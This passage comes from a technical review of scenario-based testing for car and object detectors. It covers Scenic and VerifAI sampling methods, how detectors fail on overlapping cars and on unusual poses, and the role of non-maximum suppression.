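In *3D Environment Modeling for Falsification and Beyond with Scenic 3.0*, Vin, Kashiwa and colleagues (2023) replaced the flat rectangles with three-dimensional shapes. Objects now have yaw, pitch and roll instead of a single heading, so a car can sit correctly on a sloping road. Collision checks use the objects' actual shapes, so two objects whose bounding boxes overlap can still share a scene if they do not touch.

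For tests of partly hidden cars, the larger change is that Scenic 3 determines visibility by tracing rays from the viewer towards the object and accounting for whatever blocks them. In one example, a car approaches a junction behind a row of buildings, and the tester keeps it out of sight until it is close with a single line: `require (not ego can see car) until distance to car < 75`. Scenic 2 would have labelled the car visible through the buildings, and users had to filter out such images by hand.

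The same check would remove completely hidden cars from the overlap program. But `can see` gives only a yes or no, so a tester who wants cars that are 30 to 50 percent hidden still has to calculate the hidden fraction, either with a formula like the one above or by counting pixels in the rendered image.

### Choosing which scenes to render

A program with several random values defines more scenes than anyone can render, so the tester has to choose among them. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) describes the falsification toolkit VerifAI, which accepts a Scenic program and offers several samplers. Active samplers use earlier results to choose the next scene, while passive samplers do not. The toolkit stores each failing scene as a row in an error table, with one column per feature.

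| Method | Next scene | What it needs | Where it works best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | Any scene, with equal probability | Cheap images, a pass or fail | Estimating how often the program's scenes fail |
| Grid | The next fixed step along an axis | Exact control of a few features, a pass or fail | Mapping two or three features completely |
| Low-discrepancy sequence | A gap between earlier points | Exact control, a pass or fail | Covering a space with few images |
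| Cross-entropy | More from ranges that gave failures | Feedback after each batch | Collecting many similar failures |
| Bayesian optimisation | Where a low score is most plausible | A graded score, repeatable results, few features | Tests in which each run is expensive |

A grid is the easiest to read but soon becomes too large as features are added. Ten values for each of three features make 1,000 scenes. With 14 features, even three values for each make 4,782,969 scenes.

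Low-discrepancy sequences avoid this growth by spreading any number of points evenly. VerifAI uses one called the Halton sequence. The first coordinate of point n is found by writing n in base 2, reversing the digits and placing them after "0.". The second coordinate uses base 3, the third base 5, and so on through the prime numbers. For example, 6 is 110 in base 2, which becomes 0.011, or 3/8, and 20 in base 3, which becomes 0.02, or 2/9. The first coordinates run 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8, 3/8, so each new point falls in a gap. In a pedestrian-crossing test, Majumdar, Mathur and colleagues (2019) found in *Paracosm* that Halton points were more evenly spread than random ones. The advantage weakens as features are added. The thirteenth and fourteenth coordinates use bases 41 and 43, and in those two dimensions the first 40 points all lie on one straight line.

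Cross-entropy sampling starts from a probability distribution over the features and moves it towards the values that have led to failures. The version that Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues (2021) describe in *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* divides each feature into equal ranges, or buckets. It finds failures quickly but tends to keep returning to the same region. Their remedy is a multi-armed bandit sampler, which gives each bucket j the value

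Q = (share of tests in bucket j that failed) + √(2 ln t / T)

where t is the number of tests so far and T is the number in that bucket. The sampler chooses the bucket with the highest Q. Suppose that after 100 tests one bucket has had 50 tests and 10 failures, and another has had 5 tests and none. The first scores 0.20 + 0.43 = 0.63 and the second 0 + 1.36 = 1.36, so the second gets the next test despite its clean record. Both samplers treat the features separately, which is a limitation. If a detector fails only on near cars to the left and far cars to the right, every bucket looks equally bad, and neither sampler can represent the pattern.

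Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores so far. The model predicts a score for each untried scene, with an uncertainty, and the method renders a scene that is likely to score low or whose score is very uncertain. Researchers have used it to search weather settings. It needs a graded score, such as the IoU margin, and works poorly when that margin drops abruptly because the detector no longer detects the car. It also works less well when repeated runs of the same scene give different scores, since one low score may then be chance. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, note that some industrial simulators and driving software are not deterministic.

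All these methods treat the renderer as a black box. If the renderer computes how each pixel changes with an object's pose, a tester can instead use gradients to guide the search, as Alcorn and colleagues did with single objects.

### What the searches found

An active search can find combinations that people might not think to test. Dreossi and colleagues used VerifAI to test a simulated car that had to steer around a broken-down vehicle and some traffic cones. A neural network based on SqueezeDet estimated the distance to the cones, and the car was supposed to change lanes 15 metres before them. The search varied the positions and headings of all objects, the colour of the broken-down vehicle, and the test car's speed and reaction time. It showed that the network did not detect the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange, so the car changed lanes too late and crashed.

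*Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) compared samplers on a detector alone, using a generator that pastes one to three cars onto road photographs. The generator's 14 features included the background, the cars' positions, and the brightness and contrast of the image. An image counted as a failure if precision or recall fell below 0.75, so a single missed car was enough. Each sampler had 10,000 tries against the detector, SqueezeDet.

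| Sampler | Failing images in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|
| Uniform random, with a minimum distance between failures | 96 |
| Uniform random | 103 |
| Halton | 287 |
| Guided by the error table | 329 |

For the last row, the researchers first narrowed the search to features that were common among earlier failures, such as certain car models and backgrounds. The 329 therefore leaves out the random search that found those failures. On these numbers Halton is the better choice, since it found almost as many failures without needing earlier ones. But the same study reports that finding a failing image took 92 seconds with Halton and only 30 with uniform sampling. Both results can be right only if a Halton try took more than eight times as long as a random one, and nothing in the method explains such a difference. The ranking of Halton and uniform sampling is therefore less certain than it appears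 from the table.

Viswanadha and colleagues compared samplers on complete driving simulations in CARLA, where a run can take a minute or more. They ran each sampler for 30 minutes on each of seven traffic scenarios and counted a failure when two vehicles came within 5 metres of each other. Cross-entropy found the most failures, the bandit sampler slightly fewer and Halton the fewest. The bandit sampler's failures were more varied than cross-entropy's. Running five simulations in parallel multiplied the number of tests by 2.7 to 5.

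In a harder test, the camera car had to keep its distance from each of five other vehicles. When only a scene that broke all five requirements counted as a failure, cross-entropy found none, because scenes that broke fewer gave it no signal. The bandit sampler used an order of priority among the requirements and built up from scenes that broke one or two of them. It found scenes that broke all five. A detector test with several cars has the same structure, so a score that counts the missed cars should guide a search better than a single pass or fail.

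The choice between random sampling and a search that learns from each result often depends on how long each test takes. At a minute per run, 10,000 random tests take about a week, so the more complicated search is worth using. A detector test on still images needs only one rendered frame per scene, so a tester can often sample at random and keep the statistics simple.

### Failure rates under directed search

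The simple statistics of random sampling matter because a directed search changes the failure rate it appears to measure. Suppose 1 percent of a program's scenes are hard, and the detector fails on half of these and on 1 percent of the rest. Under random sampling, it fails on about 1.5 percent of scenes. A search that has learned to pick hard scenes 90 percent of the time will record failures in about 45 percent of its tests. The detector is the same in both cases, so the higher figure mostly reflects how well the search found hard scenes.

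In the 2018 study, SqueezeDet had a precision and recall of about 98 percent on random images from the generator. On a test set of failures that cross-entropy sampling had found with the same generator, its precision was 37 percent and its recall 49 percent.

Viswanadha and colleagues therefore calculated confidence intervals only for Halton sampling, which they treat as an approximation of uniform sampling. The counts in the table above are a reason for caution even with Halton sampling. The uniform sampler's 103 failures imply a failure rate between about 0.8 and 1.2 percent, with 95 percent confidence, while Halton's 287 would imply 2.9 percent for the same detector and space. The two rates would have been close if both samplers had covered the space evenly.

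A tester can in principle correct for the bias of a directed search by weighting each result by the scene's probability under the program, divided by its probability under the search. This requires knowing both probabilities and continuing to sample every region, because weighting can't recover failures in a region the search has stopped visiting.

Even a correct failure rate estimated by uniform sampling applies only to the program's scenes, not to real traffic. In Kim and colleagues' setup, a program that does not specify the weather draws it uniformly from the game's 14 types. Three of these are snowy (light snow, snow and blizzard), so more than a fifth of the scenes have snow, whatever the time of year. To estimate the failure rate on a real road, the tester would have to replace such defaults with measured frequencies of weather, traffic density and vehicle positions on that road.

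## What happens when cars overlap in the image?

Fremont and colleagues wrote the overlap program described in the previous section to test an obvious hard case for a detector, a car partly behind another. Their results depend on the comparison images. The detector's boxes were less precise on the overlap images than on ordinary images from the game, but it found a larger share of the cars. When the comparison images also contained exactly two cars, its boxes were almost as precise on the overlap images, but it missed about four times as many cars in them.

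### Lower precision, higher recall

Fremont and colleagues trained SqueezeDet on 5,000 of the "Matrix" images from the game. They tested it on 200 other Matrix images and on 200 images from the overlap program, counting a predicted box as correct if its IoU with a true box exceeded 0.5. They repeated the training eight times, each with a different random selection of Matrix images. In each run, they saved ten versions of the network late in training and kept the one with the highest sum of precision and recall.

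| Test images | Precision | Recall | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix | 72.9 ± 3.7 | 37.1 ± 2.1 | 36.1 ± 1.1 |
| Overlap | 62.8 ± 6.1 | 65.7 ± 4.0 | 61.7 ± 2.2 |

Precision was 10 points lower on the overlap images, which Fremont and colleagues attribute to poorer bounding boxes. This is plausible, because a badly placed box counts as a false positive, but duplicate boxes and boxes drawn where there is no car also lower precision, and the scores do not separate these errors. The 200 overlap images contain 400 cars, so a recall of 65.7 percent means the detector found about 263 and missed about 137. At a precision of 62.8 percent, 263 correct boxes imply roughly 156 false ones. That is enough for every missed car to have had a misplaced box, but the totals would be the same if the detector had overlooked some cars and drawn boxes where there were none.

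The overlap images may be easier for other reasons, so the rise in recall does not mean that overlap helps. Fremont and colleagues suggest that having only two cars in each image makes them easier, since a Matrix image can contain many. Distance probably matters too, because the overlap program keeps its cars within or close to 30 metres of the camera, whereas a Matrix image can include cars far down the road. Average precision rose along with recall because it can't be high when a detector never finds most of the cars.

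This test therefore does not show that overlap makes SqueezeDet miss more cars. Even the drop in precision may have other causes, because the Matrix test images came from the same collection as the training images and the overlap images did not.

### The same comparison with two cars in every image

An appendix to the same study makes a cleaner comparison. Fremont and colleagues generated 1,000 training images from a program that places two cars on the road with no rule for their positions relative to each other. Some of these cars overlapped, but on average much less than in images from the overlap program. They tested the detector on 400 new images from each program, again over eight training runs.

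| Test images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary two-car scenes | 96.5 ± 1.0 | 95.7 ± 0.5 |
| Overlap | 94.6 ± 1.1 | 82.1 ± 1.4 |

Both test sets contain 800 cars, so the number of cars can't explain this difference. The detector missed about 34 cars in the ordinary scenes and 143 in the overlap scenes. If it missed front cars at the same rate as cars in ordinary scenes, about 126 of the 143 were rear cars, which is nearly a third of the 400 rear cars.

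Most of the missed cars had no box of their own. The detector found 657 cars in the overlap scenes with a precision of 94.6 percent, which implies only about 37 false boxes. At most about 37 of the missed cars can therefore have had a misplaced box, and about 100 or more had none. These counts are approximate, partly because Fremont and colleagues took the best precision and recall from several saved versions of the network, but the pattern is clearly the opposite of the Matrix result.

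The size of the effect is less certain, because the overlap program produces some completely hidden cars and many pairs in full view. The training data also contained few heavily overlapping pairs, and adding more raised the network's recall, as a later section describes.

### When suppression deletes a real car

One possible cause of a missing box is non-maximum suppression, the step that removes duplicate boxes. Suppose two cars have true boxes of the same height, each 100 pixels wide, and the second is 25 pixels to the right of the first. Their IoU is 0.6, as in the earlier example of a box shifted by a quarter of its width. With a suppression threshold of 0.5, the detector deletes the lower-scoring box, even if both predicted boxes match the true ones exactly.

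For two equal boxes shifted sideways by a fraction s of their width, the IoU is (1 − s)/(1 + s). A threshold of 0.5 deletes the second box if the shift is less than a third of the width. That limit is about 18 percent at a threshold of 0.7 and about 54 percent at 0.3.

The formula also suggests that suppression caused few of the misses in the overlap test. The program shifts the second car by at least 1.25 metres, which is 69 percent of the width of a car seen from directly behind. At that shift, two boxes of similar size have an IoU of only about 0.2. If both cars are turned by 10 degrees and appear 2.5 metres wide, the IoU is about a third. To reach 0.5, they would have to appear nearly 4 metres wide or more, which happens only when the camera sees much of their sides. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore usually keep both boxes if they were accurate, although inaccurate boxes can overlap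 more. In most of the missed cases, the network probably never produced a good second box.

Suppression matters more in rows of parked or queuing cars. In *Learning to Separate*, Yang, Ablavsky and colleagues (2019) measured its effect on 3,722 real photographs from KITTI. They grouped the cars by the highest IoU between each car's true box and any other car's, then changed only the suppression threshold. The scores are average precision.

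| Suppression threshold | IoU with another car up to 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.5 | Above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 94.3 | 76.6 | 35.1 |
| 0.5 | 93.6 | 85.2 | 50.6 |
| 0.6 | 91.6 | 82.9 | 55.5 |
| 0.7 | 46.3 | 27.2 | 57.2 |

No single threshold suits the cars in both the first and last columns. A low threshold removes correct boxes from cars in the last column. A high one keeps some of these boxes but also keeps duplicates on cars that are easy to see, and at 0.7 the duplicates halve the score in the first column.

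The score of 50.6 at a threshold of 0.5 is about what the geometry predicts. If two cars overlap by more than 0.5, both belong to the last column, and suppression deletes one of two accurate boxes, so recall for such pairs can't exceed one half. At 0.3, suppression can keep one box in a tight row and delete several of its neighbours, which would explain the even lower score.

The same trade-off appears with other sensors. *Coordinate Frame Recovery, Per Class NMS and Null Return Modelling* (2026) describes a detector for laser scans in which pedestrians stood close together. Raising the suppression threshold for pedestrians from 0.3 to 0.7 increased mean average precision over all classes from 0.075 to 0.43, while switching suppression off for pedestrians reduced it to 0.038. The final system kept the threshold at 0.3 for vehicles.

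### One box around two cars

A detector can also draw a single box around both cars. In the example with the 25-pixel shift, a merged box is 125 pixels wide and has an IoU of 0.8 with each car. It counts as a correct detection of one car, and the other car counts as a miss. Precision for the image is 100 percent and recall is 50 percent, the same as if suppression had deleted the second box.

If the shift is 50 pixels, the merged box is 150 pixels wide and its IoU with each car is 0.67. At a matching threshold of 0.5, the result is the same as before. At 0.7, the box matches neither car, so precision and recall are both zero. A tester can tell merging from suppression by saving the boxes before the suppression step. If the saved boxes include a good one for each car, suppression deleted one of them. If they include only wide boxes across both cars, the network merged the cars.

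Merging still occurs with current detectors. In *TSBOW*, Huynh, Tran and colleagues (2026) found that detectors often report two or three partly hidden vehicles as one object in traffic camera footage. *MicroVision* (2026), a study of pedestrians, cyclists and e-scooters in real street images, reports a related error. Its two best detectors sometimes include a neighbouring object, such as a suitcase, in a pedestrian's box.

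### Features from the wrong car

The third mechanism starts earlier in the network. A detector predicts a box from the image features in and around it. If the front car hides more than half of the rear car's width, the centre of the rear car's full box lies on the front car. The features there come from the front car's paint, windows and lights, but the network has to use them to detect a second car with a different outline. Yang and colleagues note that heavily overlapping boxes tend to produce similar features, which makes it hard to tell which car each box belongs to.

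The resulting errors can come with high confidence. *Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation* (2026) tested Grounding DINO and two other current models on a can standing among other objects. As the can became heavily hidden, the share of each model's confident detections that landed on it fell to almost zero. Grounding DINO's confidence did not correlate with how much of the can was visible. The experiment did not involve cars, but it shows why a tester should not take high confidence as a sign that the detector has found the hidden object.

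The distance error that Lyssenko and colleagues found in simulated scenes also occurs in real photographs. In a KITTI image in *Occlusion for Free* (2026), the estimated distance to a partly hidden pedestrian is 20.8 metres based on height but 13.6 metres based on depth. For a fully visible pedestrian in the same image, the two estimates are 10.5 and 10.7 metres. *Occlusion for Free* uses such differences to detect occlusion.

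When very little of a vehicle is visible, the detector may label it correctly but draw the box around only the visible part. *DOMino-YOLO* (2025), a study of vehicles seen from drones, shows a truck almost entirely hidden by trees. The detector labels it a truck, but the box is far too small.

### Changing or removing suppression

Soft-NMS, an early remedy, lowers the scores of overlapping boxes instead of deleting them. On Yang and colleagues' most heavily overlapping cars, it raised average precision to 54.6, from 50.6 with ordinary suppression at a threshold of 0.5. But it penalizes a second car's box in the same way as a duplicate, and *Learned Non-Maximum Suppression for 3D Object Detection* (2026) points out that someone still has to choose how quickly the scores fall.

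Yang and colleagues instead trained the detector to predict whether two boxes belong to the same car. For each box, the network produces four weights from the image features. It multiplies these by the box's horizontal position, vertical position, width and height, then adds the results to get a single number, called an embedding. Training makes the embeddings similar for boxes on the same car and different for overlapping boxes on different cars.

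The suppression step then deletes a box only if it overlaps the higher-scoring box too much and their numbers are close. The difference needed to keep both boxes grows with the overlap. In the version that did best on heavily overlapping cars, it is 2.6 times the square of the IoU, so two boxes with an IoU of 0.6 are both kept if their numbers differ by more than 0.94.

This raised average precision on the heavily overlapping cars to 62.1 and left the score for nearly separate cars at 93.6. Both parts of the embedding were needed. In a separate comparison on the heavily overlapping cars, the combination scored 61.5, a version based only on appearance scored 55.6, and one that used box geometry with fixed weights scored 38.1. The remaining gap of more than 30 points between the two groups suggests that suppression is only part of the problem. On KITTI's official hard level, where most cars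 overlap less, the gain over ordinary suppression was only about 2 points.

Another approach trains the detector not to let its boxes drift towards neighbouring objects. *DOMino-YOLO* does this with a repulsion loss, which penalises overlap between predicted boxes for different objects. Without this penalty, the detector found fewer heavily hidden vehicles, but doubling the penalty from its best setting slightly reduced accuracy. Some limit is expected, because the correct boxes for two overlapping cars also overlap.

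Detectors in the DETR family need no suppression step because they learn to avoid duplicates. Training pairs each true box with exactly one prediction and treats the other predictions as background. At test time the detector keeps a fixed number of its highest-scoring predictions without checking whether they overlap, so it can keep both boxes in the example with an IoU of 0.6.

*Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (2025), an overview of the YOLO line, points out that removing suppression does not by itself solve severe occlusion. It recommends that benchmarks report results separately by crowding, object size, overlap between objects and how much of each object is hidden.

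### Current detectors on partly hidden vehicles

Huynh and colleagues ran one of the largest recent tests on real images. They recorded 198 videos from traffic cameras in Suwon, South Korea, and trained four detectors on labelled frames from the videos. The test set has 29,621 frames and almost 690,000 labelled objects, including pedestrians and several kinds of vehicle.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | Mean average precision at IoU 0.5 |
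|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8x | 0.783 | 0.705 | 0.733 |
| YOLO11x | 0.786 | 0.696 | 0.734 |
| YOLOv12x | 0.806 | 0.662 | 0.744 |
| RT-DETR-x | 0.731 | 0.740 | 0.718 |

RT-DETR, the only DETR-family detector of the four, found the most objects but had the lowest precision and mean average precision. Its recall may be higher partly because it reports more detections overall, so the comparison does not show that removing suppression solves the overlap problem.

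Cars were much easier to detect than the average object. YOLOv12x found 93.2 percent of them, with a precision of 95.9 percent. These figures cover all cars, most of which are probably not heavily overlapped. By the study's measure, about 13 percent of labelled objects overlap heavily with another. If the same share applies to cars and every missed car was in that group, recall on heavily overlapped cars would be only about 46 percent. We can't determine from the published average where the true figure lies between that and near-perfect recall.

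The test frames also came from the same videos as the training frames. On a separate set with different roads, the detector's recall on cars was 86.9 percent, compared with 29.5 percent for the same network trained on UA-DETRAC, an older collection of traffic video. Changing the training images made far more difference here than changing among the four detectors did in the first comparison.

*MicroVision* gives more support to the DETR family. RF-DETR handled partly visible objects better than YOLO11 did, including those cut off by the edge of the image. The evidence for this is example images of pedestrians and small vehicles, not a separate score for hidden cars.

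Even a detector without a suppression step misses a vehicle that the camera can't see. *A Geometry-Informed Computer Vision Method for Detecting and Examining Overtaking Vehicles* (2026) used RT-DETR on video from a moving bicycle. The system confirmed 308 of 315 overtaking vehicles. In four of the seven misses, a vehicle in the nearer lane blocked the view of another in the farther lane for too long. In the other three, RT-DETR detected the vehicle only intermittently or too late. The recall of 97.8 percent counts whole overtaking events, so a vehicle that disappears for a few frames can still count as found. A test on single images would count each of those frames as a miss.

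*OccDet Calib*, a published table of detection counts, shows how YOLOv8m's recall changes as more of an object is hidden, using 2,000 objects at each of five occlusion levels. Recall is 81 percent at level 0, 77 at 0.2, 73 at 0.4, 65 at 0.6 and 44 at 0.8, so it falls 4 points in the first step and 21 in the last. The number of false boxes hardly changes between the lowest and highest levels, from 5,542 to 5,577. The table does not separate cars from other objects, so the exact values may not apply to traffic, but the pattern is similar to the two-car test, with many more misses and few additional false boxes.

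Whether a detector finds a partly hidden vehicle depends on more than the share that is hidden. In *DOMino-YOLO*'s mixture of rendered and real drone images, the detector found 89 percent of fully visible buses and 85 percent of buses in the most heavily hidden group, but only 15 percent of bicycles in that group. This may be because a small visible part of a bus can still contain many pixels, while the same share of a bicycle may contain only a few. The most heavily hidden groups contain few examples, so their percentages are uncertain.

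Vassilev and colleagues tested occlusion in CARLA with an ambulance that partly covered a stop sign. YOLOv8 recognised the sign later as the vehicle approached, so hiding part of the sign was enough to delay detection. Suppression is unlikely to matter here, because the sign and the ambulance have very different boxes and belong to different classes.

A second viewpoint can recover some of what one camera can't see. In *Comparative Benchmarking of Single-View and Multi-View Models for Partially Obscured Object Detection*, a Duke University student project, a YOLO detector had an accuracy of 7.7 percent on objects less than 40 percent visible. BEVFormer, which combines images from several cameras, stayed above 30 percent but still failed on most of these objects.

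## Which orientations and distances defeat recognition?

A car in full view can go unrecognised if it lies on its side or appears very small, but an upright car at close range is nearly always recognised, whichever way it faces. The best-known evidence comes from Alcorn and colleagues. The main classifier they tested correctly named familiar objects in only about 3 percent of random poses. But hardly any of those poses would occur in traffic, and some newer networks do much better on similar tests.

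### Searching for a pose that produces a wrong label

Alcorn and colleagues used 30 three-dimensional models, about two thirds of them vehicles and the rest objects such as a traffic light, an umbrella and a German shepherd. Three of the six pose numbers place the object's centre within the camera's view, and the other three are angles. Yaw turns a vehicle left or right on the road, pitch tips it nose up or nose down, and roll tips it towards its side. They mainly tested Inception-v3, a Google image classifier that divides its confidence among the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

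The search begins with a wrong label, say "fireboat" for a fire engine. It then looks for the pose that makes the classifier most confident in that label:

w* = arg max over w of f_t(R(w))

Here w is the list of six pose numbers, R(w) is the rendered image, and f_t is the probability the classifier assigns to the wrong label t. The object's shape and paint, the light and the background stay fixed, so only a change of pose can raise the probability.

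A program can climb towards such a pose if it knows how the probability changes as the object moves. Ordinary renderers do not supply this gradient, because a pixel at the edge of an object jumps from one colour to another. Alcorn and colleagues therefore compared three searches. Random search tries 10 poses at each of 30 distances, then concentrates on the two most promising distances. The finite-difference search nudges each pose number slightly up and slightly down, renders both images and estimates the gradient from the difference:

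gradient = (L(w + h/2) − L(w − h/2)) / h, with h = 0.001

L is a loss that falls as the wrong label becomes more probable. The program moves the object a small step in the direction that lowers L and repeats this 100 times. The third search uses a differentiable renderer, which blends colours at the edges so that the program can calculate the gradient directly.

Each search method was given 50 trials for every pairing of an object with one of its 50 most common wrong labels. In the median case, random search reached the chosen label in 78 percent of trials, finite differences in 92 percent and the differentiable renderer in 32 percent. The differentiable renderer gave noisy gradients. It also produced slightly different images, so its result is not strictly comparable with the other two.

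Finite differences have a smaller advantage over random search than it seems, because each step takes 18 images instead of one. The program stores each angle as a sine and a cosine, which brings the total to nine numbers, and each number needs two renders. When rendering takes little compute, random search is also a reasonable choice here.

Later methods search for whole regions of failure. In *SADA*, Hamdi, Müller and Ghanem (2018) trained a generative network to propose camera and light settings under which YOLOv3 fails. *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) searches over viewpoints of objects that a neural network has reconstructed from several photographs, so the tester does not need an artist-built 3D model.

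### Three million random poses per object

For their main measurement, Alcorn and colleagues drew three million random poses of each object, with no target label, and counted how often Inception-v3 named the object correctly. The median accuracy over the 30 objects was 3.09 percent, compared with an average of 83.23 percent on ordinary views. For the vehicles alone, the median was about 2 percent. The jeep scored lowest, at 0.29 percent, and the motor scooter scored highest among the vehicles, at 20.49 percent.

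Some of these errors would not matter to a car detector. ImageNet has separate classes for jeeps, minivans, pickups and police vans, so labeling a jeep as a minivan counts as an error. But confusions between vehicle types explain only part of the result, because the wrong labels included 990 of the 1,000 classes.

A third of the poses had bright light, a third medium and a third dark. For the median object, accuracy differed by 2.29 percentage points between the best and worst settings. Alcorn and colleagues correctly conclude that accuracy is low in any light, but light may still matter, because 2.29 points is a large change for a classifier that is right only 3 percent of the time. All three settings used white light from directly above, so none resembled headlights or a low sun.

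Tests with balls, which look much the same from every side, suggest that orientation, more than distance or the renderer, caused most of the errors on vehicles. Under the same random search and at the same range of distances, the classifier was wrong on only 4 or 5 percent of images of three soccer balls. The error rate was 47 percent for a volleyball and 48 percent for a ping-pong ball, but many of the wrong labels were reasonable, such as "golf ball" for the ping-pong ball.

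### How small a change is enough?

Alcorn and colleagues also started from poses that Inception-v3 recognised and changed one number at a time. For each of 100 starting poses per object, they tried 100 random new values of that number. The table gives medians.

| What changes | New values that cause an error | Smallest change that causes one |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 42% | 2.0 pixels |
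| Vertical position | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
| Distance | 81% | 5.4% of the object's box area |
| Yaw | 69% | 10.31° |
| Pitch | 83% | 8.02° |
| Roll | 81% | 9.17° |

The last column shows the distance to the nearest error found. For a typical starting pose, at least one of the 100 new yaw values caused an error, and the nearest such value was about 10 degrees away. Other turns of 10 degrees may have been harmless. The starting poses were also random ones that the classifier recognised, so many may already have been close to failure.

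Small turns from upright impair recognition much less. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) turned objects 10 degrees from their usual pose and had five large vision networks choose between two names for each image. The networks chose the right name 91 to 100 percent of the time. Having only two options made this test easier, but the results don't suggest that a 10-degree turn generally defeats recognition.

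### What counted as a YOLOv3 failure

Alcorn and colleagues then checked whether poses that fooled the classifier also fooled a detector, YOLOv3. They used 13 objects that YOLOv3 recognised well in ordinary views and that have a matching class in COCO, its training dataset. For each object, they took 1,350 poses that Inception-v3 had mislabelled with a confidence of at least 0.9. YOLOv3 failed on 75.5 percent of these poses.

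To pass, YOLOv3 had to find a single object in the image and give it the right class. The confidence threshold was 0.5 and the suppression threshold 0.4. The test ignored IoU, so a badly placed box with the right class would pass. The written description divides correct labels by the number of boxes returned, but the published counts use the number of images as the denominator. If the counts are right, an image with no box also counts as a failure.

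The average combines very different results for vehicles and other objects. YOLOv3 still recognised the jeans in 70 percent of the failing poses and the umbrella in 67 percent. The table shows how many images it got right for the six road vehicles.

| Object and required class | Upright, at different yaw angles | Poses Inception-v3 recognised | Poses Inception-v3 got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| School bus (bus) | 36 of 36 | 18 of 30 | 4 of 1,350 |
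| Moving van (truck) | 36 of 36 | 24 of 30 | 15 of 1,350 |
| Trailer truck (truck) | 36 of 36 | 22 of 30 | 26 of 1,350 |
| Police van (car) | 36 of 36 | 25 of 30 | 55 of 1,350 |
| Estate car (car) | 34 of 36 | 30 of 30 | 232 of 1,350 |
| Motor scooter (motorcycle) | 36 of 36 | 18 of 30 | 384 of 1,350 |

The failure rate for these vehicles was 91 percent, well above the published average. Some of the failures may be confusions between cars, trucks and buses, which matter less if the goal is only to avoid a collision.

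Alcorn and colleagues report that poses that fool one network transfer to others. AlexNet failed on 99.9 percent of the poses that had fooled Inception-v3, and ResNet-50 failed on 99.4 percent. But AlexNet also failed on 99.67 percent of random poses of the same objects, so its failure rate is weak evidence of transfer. The wrong labels are better evidence of a shared weakness. When ResNet-50 was wrong, it gave the same label as Inception-v3 in 27.7 percent of cases, which is very unlikely to happen by chance with 1,000 classes.

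### How many of the random poses belong on a road?

The 97 percent error rate depends heavily on how Alcorn and colleagues sampled the poses. They drew pitch and roll uniformly from the full circle, so both fall within 20 degrees of zero in only (40/360)², or 1.2 percent, of draws. A vehicle pitched and rolled by half a turn each is also upright, facing the other way, and counting poses within 20 degrees of that one doubles the share to 2.5 percent. In the other 97.5 percent of draws, the vehicle is tilted more steeply than it would be on any normal road.

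Distance further reduces the share of draws that resemble ordinary views. The differentiable renderer's setup, which closely matched the main one, placed objects 2 to 30 units from the camera, while the ordinary views used distances of 4, 6 and 8 units. If the main test used the same range, nearly four fifths of its draws placed the object farther away than any ordinary view did, and only about one in 190 was both within 20 degrees of upright and no more than 8 units away.

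A classifier that recognised every ordinary view in the sample and nothing else would score about 0.5 percent. Inception-v3's score of 3.09 percent is therefore low mainly because so few of the sampled views are ordinary.

### Yaw in ordinary traffic

Of the three angles, only yaw varies widely on every road, and the upright views in the table above test it separately. YOLOv3 recognised the six vehicles in 214 of 216 such views. The selection of objects somewhat inflates this result, because Alcorn and colleagues dropped those on which YOLOv3 scored 70 percent or less. The cab, the minivan and the sports car are not among the 13 objects kept, although they would fit COCO's car class. Still, changing yaw alone rarely stopped YOLOv3 from recognising a large, upright vehicle on a plain background.

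The angle from which a camera sees a car depends on the car's position as well as its heading. If a car is parallel to the camera car, 5 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side, the camera sees it from about 31 degrees off its long axis. Boreiko, Hein and Metzen (2024), in *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation*, account for this when they place cars in scenes made by an image generator. They produce nine versions of each scene to separate errors caused by the arrangement from those specific to one image. All but one of their detectors did worst on an SUV seen from the front or rear. The SUV also looks narrowest from these angles, so its smaller size in the image may be part of the reason.

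Yaw also affects detection in real camera footage. *PaniCar* (2025), a study of emergency-vehicle lights, tested four older detectors on a car filmed from 5 metres away at five yaw angles. Their confidence was highest in a diagonal view and less stable at other angles. In Fremont and colleagues' scene with one car and three predicted boxes, the car was close and turned only slightly, and a later section examines which of its features caused the error.

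Recognising that two views show the same car is harder than recognising a car in each. Mots'oehli and Babeli (2026), in *Front-to-Back*, asked people and seven vision-language models (which take images and text and answer in text) to match a vehicle seen from the front to one of at least three seen from behind. People were right in 94.0 percent of cases, and the models were much less reliable. A system that follows one car from camera to camera has to do this matching, but a detector does not need to.

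### Vehicles on their side or roof

Large pitch and roll angles matter after a crash, when a vehicle may lie across the lane in a position few training photographs show. To a level camera, a car on its roof looks like an ordinary car photograph turned upside down. A car on its side may show its roof or underside, which ordinary street photographs rarely include.

Ollikka and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which networks trained on rotated pictures recognised objects well when they were rotated within the picture, but not when the rotation brought another side of the object into view. The networks did worst on objects turned 90 degrees from their usual pose. A car on its side may therefore be harder to recognise than one on its roof, although the comparison used many kinds of object.

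*OOD-CV-v2* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested detectors on real photographs of objects in poses absent from the training set. The photographs cover ten classes, including cars and buses, and the poses include more than overturned vehicles. Mean average precision fell from 40.6 to 30.4 for Faster R-CNN and from 43.9 to 33.4 for RetinaNet. Both detectors lost about a quarter of their score, a much smaller drop than on random renders.

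The loss is much greater when the surroundings are unusual too. Faster R-CNN scored 27.0 on objects in unfamiliar surroundings and 7.6 when both the pose and the surroundings were unfamiliar. If the two losses had added up, the score would have been 16.8. This is a serious concern for crash scenes, where an overturned car may lie in a ditch or among debris. Alcorn and colleagues used plain backgrounds in their renders, so they could not test for this interaction.

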